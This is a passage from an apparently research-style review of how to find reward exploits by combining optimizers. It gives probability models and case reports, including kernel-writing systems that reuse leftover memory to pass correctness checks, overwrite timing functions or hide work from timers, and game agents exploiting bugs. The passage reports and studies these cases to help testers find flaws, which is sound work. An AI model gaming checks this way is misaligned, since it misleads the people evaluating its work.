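The best split is again uneven. Five runs of A and 15 of B find 3.68 exploits on average. After 15 runs of B, exploit 2 is still hidden with probability 0.46, and A is good at finding it. One more run of A then adds 0.14 exploits on average, compared with 0.05 for one more run of B. So it can be worth giving some runs to a generally weaker optimizer if it is good at finding what the stronger one tends to miss.

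### Why more runs of the same optimizer bring less

The first formula also appears in research on *fuzzing*, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used it to explain what happens when a tester adds machines. Their data came from running two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 programs for more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took about twice as many machines. Finding additional bugs in the same time took many more, because each new bug multiplied the number of machines needed by a constant factor.

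For example, suppose an environment has a long list of exploits, and each run finds the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Twenty runs find about 4.7 exploits on average, and 40 runs find about 5.7. Doubling the budget adds only about one exploit because the second 20 runs mostly repeat what the first 20 found.

If the second 20 runs instead go to another optimizer with the same pattern of chances but a completely different list of exploits, they add 4.7 exploits instead of one. Real optimizers will overlap more than this, but the example shows how much a second optimizer could add once the first has found the exploits that are easy for it to find.

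Böhme and Falk say their result depends on a few bugs being very easy to find and many being very hard. It fails if all bugs are equally easy to find or if there is only one. They estimated results for larger numbers of machines by dividing the times from recorded runs, which assumes that adding machines speeds up a single fuzzer with no coordination overhead. Exploits in a game or coding environment may have a different spread of difficulty, and a tester there may have dozens of runs rather than millions of inputs.

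When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the findings, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed. A better way of generating inputs can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. In the notation above, pᵢ depends on both the exploit and the optimizer, so changing the optimizer can raise pᵢ, which extra runs can't do. This is a reason to try other methods, but it could equally lead the tester to replace the old method rather than combine the two.

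### When a mixture wins and when it loses

Let aᵢ be the chance that half the budget, spent on A, misses exploit i, and let bᵢ be the same for B. Spending the whole budget on A then leaves Σ aᵢ² exploits unfound on average, spending it on B leaves Σ bᵢ², and an even split leaves Σ aᵢbᵢ. Since (aᵢ − bᵢ)² is never negative, aᵢbᵢ is never more than the average of aᵢ² and bᵢ². An even split therefore leaves no more exploits unfound than the average of using A alone and using B alone.

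If runs are independent and each optimizer's chance of finding an exploit stays fixed, splitting the runs evenly between two optimizers can never do worse than giving them all to the weaker one. An experiment in which the mixture beats one of its members shows very little, because the mixture is already guaranteed to at least match one of them.

If the two methods are equally effective at the full budget, their average equals the performance of either one, so the mixture beats both unless they have identical strengths. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves this for methods of finding software faults and extends it to any number of methods. Under similar conditions, where all the methods are equally effective, the best plan is to use all of them and spread the effort as evenly as possible.

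The guarantee requires the optimizers to be equally strong. Suppose an optimizer C finds the four exploits in the table with probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. Ten runs of B and ten of C find 3.11 exploits on average, against 3.51 for 20 runs of B. Although C differs from B, switching ten runs to it lowers the average because C is less likely than B to find each of the four exploits.

Littlewood and colleagues use the *covariance* of two methods' miss rates to measure how much the methods share weaknesses. It is positive if the faults that one method tends to miss are also hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. They calculated it from an earlier experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. In the second program, 15 percent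 of the readers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, whereas 81 percent of the readers and 28 percent of the testers missed another.

In that program, where the covariance was negative, one reader and one tester together would miss 17.9 percent of the faults, compared with 25.3 percent for two readers and 32.9 percent for two testers. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair would still miss the fewest faults, at 19.9 percent compared with 23.5 percent for two readers and 28.2 percent for two testers. So combining two methods can help even when they don't have opposite weaknesses. These figures are calculated from individual miss rates, and nobody observed the actual pairs.

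Negative covariance doesn't guarantee that mixing methods will do better, either. Littlewood and colleagues sorted the faults into two types and used the average miss rates for each type to predict results for a new program with equal numbers of both. Two testers would miss 19.2 percent of the faults and the mixed pair 19.4 percent. That difference may not be real, because averaging within a type hides differences between faults, which makes repeated use of one method look better than it is. On the original data, the same averaging understated what two testers would miss by about six percentage points. The example still shows that a mixture of quite different methods can do worse than using the better one twice.

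### Searches that rule out earlier finds

The formulas assume that every run starts from scratch and has the same chance of finding an exploit as the run before. Testers usually benefit from repairing or masking each exploit as they find it, but this breaks the assumption.

If a learner settles on exactly one of three exploits per run, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, three independent runs find 1.28 distinct exploits on average, and the rarest takes an average of 100 runs to appear. If the tester instead repairs each exploit before the next run, and the learner always settles on one of those that remain, three runs find all three.

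Once the easy exploit is gone, the learner may learn the intended task or nothing at all, rather than always finding another exploit as the example assumes. If the learner missed an exploit only because it learned a more rewarding one instead, as may have happened with the ice hockey learner, the first repair can raise the chance of finding it from zero to a useful level. Repair doesn't help the learner find exploits that it misses for other reasons, such as a lack of exploration.

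Leaving known faults in place can waste test runs in software testing too. According to a 2023 post on the blog Shape of Code, many fuzzers end a run when the program crashes, so an unrepaired fault can stop run after run. The post uses a dataset from eight fuzzers run on JasPer, an image program. The dataset contains 77 distinct coding mistakes, some of which the fuzzers hit repeatedly.

Novelty search and MAP-Elites get part of this benefit without repairs, because their archives affect what the search does next. A tester who compares a single learner with a mixture that keeps an archive should therefore also give the single learner a way to rule out its earlier finds, and see how much of the mixture's advantage remains.

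### Estimating what is still unfound

A tester who has found five exploits would like to know whether a sixth is likely. One estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the exploits that have turned up exactly once:

expected new exploits in the next run ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of exploits found in exactly one of the n runs so far. If three exploits have each appeared in just one of 20 runs, the next run should find about 0.15 new exploits. If each run can find at most one exploit, that is a 15 percent chance of finding something new.

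The formula follows from the model above. Exploit i appears exactly once in n runs with probability n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the first n − 1 runs miss the exploit and the nth run finds it. Summing over all exploits gives the expected number of new exploits in the nth run.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this and related estimates from ecology into software testing. An ecologist surveying insects in a forest catches some species many times and others once, then estimates how many species the survey missed. Böhme treats each test input as a caught insect and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as the path it takes through the code, as a species. The approach relies on the idea that the rare species in a sample carry almost all the information about the missing ones.

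He ran the fuzzer AFL on a program that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would reveal a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, so these estimates were also rough upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

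The total number of paths is harder to estimate. Böhme used the Chao1 formula, which adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of species that appeared exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After 24 hours the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of a week AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the first estimate was probably much too high and the second was certainly too low.

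One likely reason is that AFL saves inputs that reach new code and mutates them further, so its chances of finding each path change as it runs. Böhme calls this problem adaptive bias and argues that it shrinks as discoveries slow down. Independent training runs with different random seeds fit the assumption better, but there are far fewer of them, so the estimate is noisy. The estimate is useless for a search that repairs each exploit when it finds it, because no exploit can appear twice.

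The estimates also apply only to exploits the particular searcher can reach. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. In the four-exploit example, if a tester ran A until every exploit it can find had appeared many times, the estimate would fall to zero even though exploit 4 was still in the environment.

The same idea can guide how to divide the budget among several searchers. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier developed a rule for this in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), while working on the security of power systems. For each searcher, the rule estimates the total probability of the interesting items it could still discover and adds a margin for uncertainty, then makes the next request to the searcher with the highest result (Bubeck et al., 2012). Bubeck and colleagues prove that the rule reaches the best possible rate of discovery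 in a limiting case, under some assumptions about the searchers. In the earlier example, such a rule should switch from B to A once B's remaining finds become scarce, without anyone knowing the probabilities in advance.

### Using the overlap between two searchers

Ecologists also estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method, called *capture-recapture*, works for exploits if two searchers look independently. Suppose the first finds 12 exploits, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first searcher found 6 of the second's 10, or 60 percent, so the tester guesses that it found 60 percent of all exploits. Twelve is 60 percent of 20:

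estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the searchers know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 exploits, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that the second searcher's finds are a fair sample of all the exploits, which is false if both searchers tend to find the same ones. Suppose 20 exploits exist, and each searcher finds any of the 10 easy ones with probability 0.9 and any of the 10 hard ones with probability 0.1. Each finds 10 on average, and they share about 8.2. The estimated total is then about 12.2, and the two lists together contain about 11.8. The tester would conclude that the search was almost complete when about eight exploits remained.

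If the exploits that are easy for one searcher are instead hard for the other, each still finds 10 on average, but they share only 1.8, so the estimated total rises to about 56. Together they find 18.2 of the 20 exploits, more than the previous pair, yet the estimate makes them look much further from finishing.

The covariance that Littlewood and colleagues use to describe mixtures explains both errors. Shared weaknesses increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, while opposite weaknesses reduce the overlap and make it too high. Two copies of one language model, or two reinforcement learning algorithms that explore in the same way, probably share many weaknesses, so it is safer to treat their estimate as a rough minimum. The estimate can also be wrong if the tester fails to recognize matching exploits. In the first example, overlooking two of the six matches would raise the estimated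 total from 20 to 30.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

People sometimes argue for diverse optimizers by citing the no-free-lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another. This means no optimizer can be the best at finding exploits in every conceivable environment, and a claim that one is better must be based on properties of the environments in question.

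Where the theorems apply, a mixture of optimizers does no better on average than its members, because the mixture is itself an algorithm.

The no-free-lunch theorems probably don't apply to real environments. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition under which they hold for a finite set of problems. All problems in the set must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the possible solutions gives a problem that is also in the set. Shuffling the scores of a boat race would produce a game in which a slight turn of the rudder could change the score from the worst to the best, and designers don't build such games. In real environments similar behaviour often earns similar scores, which is why following the score works. Igel and Toussaint likewise conclude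 that the classes of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

The No Free Lunch theorems have a further restriction that matters for searches that rule out earlier finds. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) notes that the analysis covers algorithms that never try the same point twice, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorems need not hold for algorithms that revisit points. For instance, if an environment allows 100 distinct behaviours, 20 random tries without repeats cover 20 of them, while 20 tries that may repeat cover about 18 on average. Avoiding repeats is therefore an advantage even if no optimizer is better than another at choosing new behaviours.

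### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test of diversity gives the mixture and the single learner the same total budget, which should include tuning each optimizer. If the members of the mixture share their discoveries, the copies of the single learner should be able to share theirs, because sharing can itself help. In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that saved promising inputs scaled far better when they shared those inputs than when each kept its own.

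The baseline should be the best single learner at the full budget. The most reliable way to identify it is to run every member of the mixture alone at that budget, preferably on other environments, because picking the winner from the same noisy results used in the comparison favours the baseline. The experimenters should also fix the division of runs in advance. In the worked example, the best split was five runs of A and 15 of B, but choosing it required already knowing how A and B would perform.

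Researchers comparing optimizers should write down how they will count distinct exploits before looking at the results. For example, they might count one exploit per repair needed. A finer rule can favour whichever method produces more variants of one trick. Preferably, whoever applies the rule should not know which optimizer found each exploit.

The comparison then needs many repeats with different random seeds. In the worked example, the number of exploits found in 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 for B and about the same for the even mixture. The average gap between them is only 0.03, so the experimenters would have to repeat the 20-run comparison more than 3,000 times before the gap was twice its standard error. Twenty repeats would be more than enough to show that the mixture beats A, but they could reliably detect an advantage over B only if it were much larger, perhaps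 half an exploit or more.

The comparison should use environments with planted exploits where possible. Böhme and Falk repeated their runs 20 times on a similar benchmark of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. One vulnerability turned up within 20 seconds in every run on a single machine, while others never appeared. Planted exploits need a similar range of difficulty, because if every optimizer finds all of them, or none, the comparison can't distinguish between the optimizers.

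It would also help if experimenters published a table of the exploits each run found, not just the totals. Others could then estimate pᵢ for each optimizer, try different splits of the budget, and check whether a mixture did better because its optimizers had different strengths or because one of them was better overall.

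## Case reports of exploits found by different kinds of optimizer

A case report can show that an exploit exists and that one kind of search can find it. It seldom shows whether a second kind of search would have found more exploits, because usually either nobody ran another optimizer in the same environment or the second one ran under different rules.

### Digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes includes several exploits in ordinary software. GenProg repairs programs by evolution, scoring each candidate repair by how many tests it passes. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave it and all its peers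 perfect scores. So a tester who runs several optimizers at once should give each its own copy of the environment, or one optimizer's exploit may look like a success for all of them.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They used forces so large that the value overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as very gentle braking. An exploit found this quickly is probably easy for other optimizers to find too, although the anecdote includes no other optimizers.

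Two of the stories involve methods other than evolution. In one, researchers using a non-evolutionary algorithm had identified two families of lens designs as probably optimal. Evolution then produced a design that scored twice as well but had one lens more than 20 metres thick, which the specification did not rule out. The first algorithm apparently missed this loophole, but the anecdote doesn't include the search budgets, and the first search may have started from sensible designs.

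In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board, most entrants submitted conventional search programs, but one student evolved a neural network whose output could name squares extremely far away. The network evolved to play such moves, which won games because opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The exploit depended on how the network encoded moves, so a reinforcement learning agent with the same encoding might also have found it, while an evolved player limited to nearby squares could not have.

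Lehman and colleagues gathered the stories through digital-evolution mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They say that most such results are never published, because researchers treat them as bugs to fix before the real experiment. The collection preserves cases that would otherwise be lost, but it includes almost no optimizers other than evolutionary ones, and it can't be used to estimate how many evolutionary experiments produced no exploit.

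### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, a character hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s to train agents on Q*bert and seven other Atari games, and found two exploits.

In the first exploit, the agent jumps off the platforms when an enemy is right beside it, and the enemy follows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain another, so it can do this repeatedly. Lehman and colleagues write that the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Two of the original paper's three authors also contributed to the later collection, so it is hard to say which account is right. The game awards too many points for a kill if the original account is right, or miscounts lives if the later one is.

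In the second exploit, the agent completes the first level and then jumps around, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game does not advance to the next level, the platforms start blinking, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit.

They also ran their own version of the evolution strategy that Salimans and colleagues developed at OpenAI. They ran each method three times, for ten hours on 400 processors each time. The three Q*bert agents from the simple strategy averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, and those from the OpenAI strategy averaged about 12,800, 5,100 and 4,300. Only the agent that averaged 263,000 scored high enough to have gained its points from the blinking platforms, and it still scored low in 22 of its 30 test games.

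The OpenAI strategy found the bug in none of its three runs, and the other method found it in one of three. If both had a one-in-three chance per run, the OpenAI strategy would miss it in all three runs about 30 percent of the time. One success in three runs gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 percent for the true success rate. Both methods are evolution strategies, so even a clear difference between them would be weak evidence about combining evolution with reinforcement learning.

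Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the Q*bert bug with evolution, but they ran no reinforcement learning algorithm under the same conditions, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have missed it. Earlier agents had evidently not exploited the bug fully, since Lehman and colleagues report that it raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues used settings that favoured exploits. They let each training game continue after the agent lost a life, so that it could learn tactics spanning several lives. An agent whose training games ended at the first death could not have learned to benefit from jumping off. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also left the rewards at full size, whereas developers of reinforcement learning agents sometimes clip them, which can make a huge bonus count no more than a small one.

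Training time also mattered. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested agents saved within the first two of the ten hours, the best Q*bert agent from either method averaged about 8,300 points. A tester who stopped after two hours would have seen no sign of the blinking platforms.

### Walking without feet

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot different gaits to fall back on if it was damaged. The six descriptors were the shares of time each foot touched the ground, rounded to one of five values from 0 to 100 percent, which gives 5⁶ (15,625) cells. Each search evaluated 40 million candidates in simulation over about two weeks, and the resulting map held around 13,000 gaits.

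Lehman and colleagues recount that MAP-Elites filled the cell for walking without foot contact, which the team had assumed would stay empty. The robot it found flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second when measuring contact, so it didn't count foot contact in the robot's starting position.

Lehman and colleagues count the elbow gait as a valid solution, which seems right for a robot that may have broken feet. The gait would be an exploit if the designer had rewarded low foot contact to get a light step.

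Cully and colleagues also ran other optimizers, including a policy-gradient method, to compare how well they helped a damaged robot regain its speed. None of these was set up to keep the feet off the ground, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have missed the gait. A single learner rewarded for moving fast with its feet in the air might have found it easily, but someone would have had to think of that reward, and the researchers believed such a gait was impossible. MAP-Elites tried it because it was one of the 15,625 combinations.

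### Surfing in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used the policy-gradient algorithm PPO to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Agents could grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the far edge of the play area, which the researchers expected to be the last stage.

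After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the movement action pushed an agent even when it wasn't touching the floor, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and carry it along. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that left the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics.

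A smaller search with the same algorithm would have missed the surfing. In the standard setup, the hiders learned to lock the ramps after about 132 million games, and surfing appeared after nearly three times as many. Each training update used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps. Surfing also depended on the opponents. Until the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers could use them to climb in, so seekers trained only against early hiders would have gained little from surfing.

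Baker and colleagues also trained agents with two exploration bonuses, one for reaching rarely visited states and one designed for complex observations. They measured how far the agents and boxes moved, as a rough sign of meaningful interaction. A surfing agent would have added to both distances, so we can't tell from them whether the bonuses led to this exploit or others.

### Evolving code for graphics chips

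In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolution to write fast *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found they had cheated the evaluation. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

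*Kevin* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. It explains a flaw that is probably the same one or closely related, since both projects used the KernelBench tasks. KernelBench ran the reference program just before the tested kernel, and the kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass. Kevin's developers fixed this by running the tested kernel first.

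*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later compared Sakana's evolutionary method with Kevin on the same 200 tasks. Much of the large apparent lead of Sakana's method came from loopholes, some of which gave fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. In some tasks the program could skip redundant operations, and in others the correct outputs were so small that rounding tolerance hid large errors. Without the contaminated tasks, the average speedup of Sakana's method fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

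Lange and colleagues used Kevin's published results, but Kevin's developers had already repaired the memory flaw and changed some of the tasks to make cheating harder. Kevin could not have exploited a flaw that had been removed from its environment, so these results do not show that evolution found exploits that reinforcement learning missed.

In other work, reinforcement learning did find exploits in KernelBench. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes generated code that moved work to extra streams (parallel queues on the chip), which the timer didn't measure. Other code shrank the task's parameters, or stored a result and returned it when the same input address appeared again.

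These exploits differ from Sakana's, but that doesn't show that each optimizer finds its own kind. On another kernel benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), language-model agents also hid work on unwatched streams (100 submissions) and reused stored results (67). The most common exploit was computing at lower precision than the task required (259), and another 134 submissions overwrote the timing functions. In all, the checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. Single cases can't provide such a rate, though it covers only the cheating that the checks could detect.

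An optimizer may also have found exploits that its developers didn't list. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an audit by two language models that led to six confirmed cheats, even though its developers had already corrected the baseline and added hidden tests. Sakana's published archive of about 30,000 kernels would allow a fuller count of one optimizer's exploits. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive for a speed comparison, rejecting kernels that gamed the task and moving on to the next fastest until one passed review.

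### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

AlphaEvolve also combines language models with evolution. The models rewrite programs, and an evaluator runs each one and scores the mathematical object it produces. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" observed in them.

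One loophole arose because a verifier checked only separate points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. To close the loophole, the verifier also needs a limit on how much the function can change between points. Georgiev and colleagues mention unreliable calls to cheap language models as another source of loopholes.

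They compared different language models within AlphaEvolve, but did not compare different optimizers on the flawed verifiers. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones occasionally, perhaps because a weaker model suggests different approaches. On one hard problem, though, the cheap model alone could not produce the most elaborate constructions. These results measure scores on mathematical problems, but they give some reason to try adding a cheap second model when searching for exploits.

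### Why the cases can't be added up

Comparing the exploits that different teams publish can make their optimizers seem more different than they are. Suppose two teams use different optimizers and both find the same ten exploits, but each team publishes only one, chosen at random. They will publish different exploits 90 percent of the time. A reader might then conclude that a tester needs both optimizers, even though either one would have found all ten exploits.

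Budgets are another obstacle, because a team that finds an exploit on its first attempt can publish the same report as one that finds it after 50 fruitless runs. Even papers that describe their budgets use units that are hard to convert: 40 million simulated gaits for the walking robot, 380 million games for the surfing seekers, and ten hours on 400 processors for Q*bert.

The cases are more useful as a source of realistic flaws, such as an overflowing number, leftover memory or widely spaced checks, to plant in a controlled comparison.

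## Controlled comparisons in games and simulators

In a controlled comparison, researchers run two searches in the same environment, under the same rules and with about the same budget, and count what each one finds. Games are convenient for this because testers can restart them at will and often run them faster than real time. But researchers who test games tend to measure how much of a game their agents visit, and seldom count exploits. The Electronic Arts study on ice hockey comes closest to counting them.

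### How the NHL 26 search works

In the ice hockey game NHL 26, human testers look for tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily, and they have to look again whenever the developers change the goalie or the game. Fuchs and colleagues automated part of this work on a pre-release version. Their agent controls one forward who starts near the centre line and tries to score against only the goalie.

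The agent had the same controls as a human player: two sticks, and five buttons for fake moves that draw the goalie out of position. It could act only on every fifth frame, and a filter smoothed its stick movements. Without these limits, the agent might have scored through reflexes that no human player could match.

The agent earned a reward for each goal, plus smaller rewards for bringing the puck nearer the net and for taking shots that the game's own formula rated as promising. Fuchs and colleagues trained it with Soft Actor-Critic because the algorithm's entropy bonus makes it explore and because it needs relatively little data, which matters when a full-scale game produces data slowly.

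Their algorithm, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery or RAID, repeats four steps.

1. Train a new agent until it reaches a 90 percent scoring chance or has not improved for 50,000 training steps.
2. Let the best saved version of the agent play until it has scored 100 goals. Record its average shot position and its most common type of shot, such as a backhand or a wrist shot. These two facts define its strategy.
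3. Add the strategy to a list, unless the agent's scoring chance is below 10 percent.
4. Change the reward so that the next agent earns nothing for a strategy similar to one on the list.

Two strategies are similar if they use the same type of shot from positions no more than two metres apart. A strategy z is therefore new if, for every strategy z′ on the list,

type(z) ≠ type(z′) or distance(z, z′) > 2 m.

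For example, if the list contains a backhand from a certain spot, another backhand from 1.5 metres away earns nothing, while a wrist shot from the original spot still earns the full reward. Fuchs and colleagues chose this rule after talking to the game's development team.

The list stays fixed while an agent trains. In novelty search, the archive grows during the search, so a behaviour that scores highly now may score poorly later. Fuchs and colleagues argue that such changing objectives are one reason existing methods for training varied agents are often brittle in complex games. A fixed list also lets testers with no training in machine learning adjust the search. They can widen the radius to four metres to get fewer, more distinct strategies, or start the list with strategies they already know.

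### Two strategies or ten

For comparison, Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents with the ordinary reward, each from a different random seed. Nine learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal and 11 learned a backhand from the right side, all from similar positions. The entropy bonus was not enough to produce more than two strategies.

The masked search found both of these strategies and eight more in ten iterations. Since each iteration trains one agent, the search found five times as many strategies with half as many training runs.

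Fuchs and colleagues did not set out to give the two methods equal computing time. The ten iterations of the masked search took 14 hours on one computer. The 20 ordinary runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each, so their total was between 7.6 and 48 hours. The ordinary learner may therefore have had less computing time than the masked search, or more than three times as much.

Extra time would probably not have let ordinary runs match the masked search. If each ordinary run had more than a 14 percent chance of ending in a strategy beyond the first two, the chance of 20 runs finding none would be less than 5 percent. Even at 14 percent, finding eight more strategies would take at least 57 runs on average. If those runs were as short on average as the reported times allow, they would take about 22 hours, which is still longer than the masked search took.

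A person has to review the ten strategies to decide which are exploits, because RAID can't distinguish an exploit from a strategy with a high scoring chance that the designers want players to use. When Fuchs and colleagues first ran RAID and showed the results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in manual sessions lasting hours. The exploits were still present because the researchers were using an outdated version of the game.

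The ordinary learner found only two strategies, so by the same count it found at most two exploits, which would make the advantage of masking at least threefold. This figure is rough because Fuchs and colleagues kept secret which strategies were exploits, to avoid helping players abuse them. They also don't give the total number of exploits the testers knew, so readers can't calculate what share of them RAID found.

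The match with the testers' list is still useful evidence that the six exploits were tricks people cared about and not artefacts of the two-metre rule, because the testers had found them independently. But Electronic Arts therefore already knew about them, so the study is stronger evidence that RAID can save testers' time than that it can find exploits they miss.

### Why masking can do more than repair

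If both strategies the ordinary learner found were exploits, repairing the goalie and retraining might eventually have uncovered the others, and masking would mainly reduce the number of repair rounds.

Masking also helps when the best strategy is legitimate. If the designers are happy for players to score with the snapshot from the left, they have no reason to change the goalie. The learner will then keep finding the snapshot however often they run it, and will miss a slightly weaker exploit. The invented racing game had the same problem, because proper racing scored more than circling in the car park. A tester can add the legitimate strategy to RAID's list and continue the search without changing the game.

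Masking also leaves the goalie unchanged. A repair changes the environment, so it may have created any exploit that appears afterward.

On the other hand, a mask removes only the strategies that the similarity rule describes, without repairing the weakness behind them. If one flaw in the goalie's movement makes it vulnerable to shots from three positions, RAID can list three strategies even though one repair would stop all three.

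### Behaviour that slipped past the similarity rule

In one of the two searches, the eighth agent learned to shoot from two positions, depending on where it started. RAID recorded only the average position. About a third of the agent's shots came from outside the two-metre circle around that average, so later agents could still earn the full reward for copying those shots.

In a more extreme case, an agent might take half its shots from one place and half from another five metres away, which puts the average position 2.5 metres from each. The mask would then cover a patch of ice from which the agent never shoots, so the next agent could learn exactly the same behaviour. RAID might then list the same strategy twice, with slightly different averages. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters, which would give each position its own mask.

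Another agent scored without taking a shot, which surprised the researchers. Their program originally recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it had no record of these goals to mask. They fixed this by using the puck's last position before the goal. They had assumed that a goal in hockey begins with a shot, which illustrates a general difficulty with choosing descriptors in advance.

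The rule can also miss differences between agents. In the longer search, agents 12 and 13 shot from almost the same position but skated there from opposite sides. The rule kept both because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot. If they had used the same type of shot, the second agent would have earned nothing, even though the goalie might have failed for a different reason.

### When the search ran dry

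Fuchs and colleagues let one of the two searches continue for 30 iterations, which took 48 hours. Eleven agents ended below the 10 percent cut-off, and the other 19 were spread unevenly over the search.

| Iterations | Agents trained | Strategies above the cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 to 19 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 to 30 | 11 | 3 |

The researchers stopped there because new finds were becoming rare, which they attribute to earlier agents having found most of the good strategies. This is plausible, but an agent can also fail because it gets stuck. Fuchs and colleagues allow for this by leaving failed strategies off the list, so a later agent can try the same shot again from a different random start.

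A tester could help separate these explanations by giving another optimizer the list of 19 strategies and the same masked reward. If it found a twentieth strategy with a high chance of scoring, Soft Actor-Critic must have missed it. If it also found nothing, that would be some evidence that few good strategies remained, at least under the two-metre rule. This test would take much less compute than repeating the search with a second algorithm.

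The two searches give some idea of how much random seeds matter. Most strategies from one search resembled strategies from the other, though they appeared in a different order. But the eighth strategy in each search was missing from the other, so even a masked search can miss strategies that a rerun would find.

A second algorithm should therefore get credit only for strategies beyond those that another seed of masked Soft Actor-Critic would add.

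The differences between seeds also make it hard to confirm that a fix worked. If an exploit disappears from the results after the developers change the goalie, the new search may have missed it. Replaying the old agent isn't a reliable test either, because a slight change in the goalie can make the agent fail even though a person could still use the exploit. Fuchs and colleagues therefore have human testers imitate the old strategy against the new goalie.

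The NHL study is good evidence that a learner can find more strategies if its reward excludes those already found. It does not compare algorithms, since every agent used Soft Actor-Critic. Fuchs and colleagues also did not run MAP-Elites or another quality-diversity method on the game, though shot type and position would be natural descriptors for one. To show an advantage, a varied set of optimizers would have to outperform the masked learner, which is a much stronger baseline than 20 ordinary reruns.

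### Rates of cheating under five algorithms

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compared PPO, Soft Actor-Critic, A3C, DQN and Rainbow. DQN and Rainbow estimate the value of each available action and usually choose the best. The 15 environments were five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid worlds and three tasks that the researchers built to provoke cheating.

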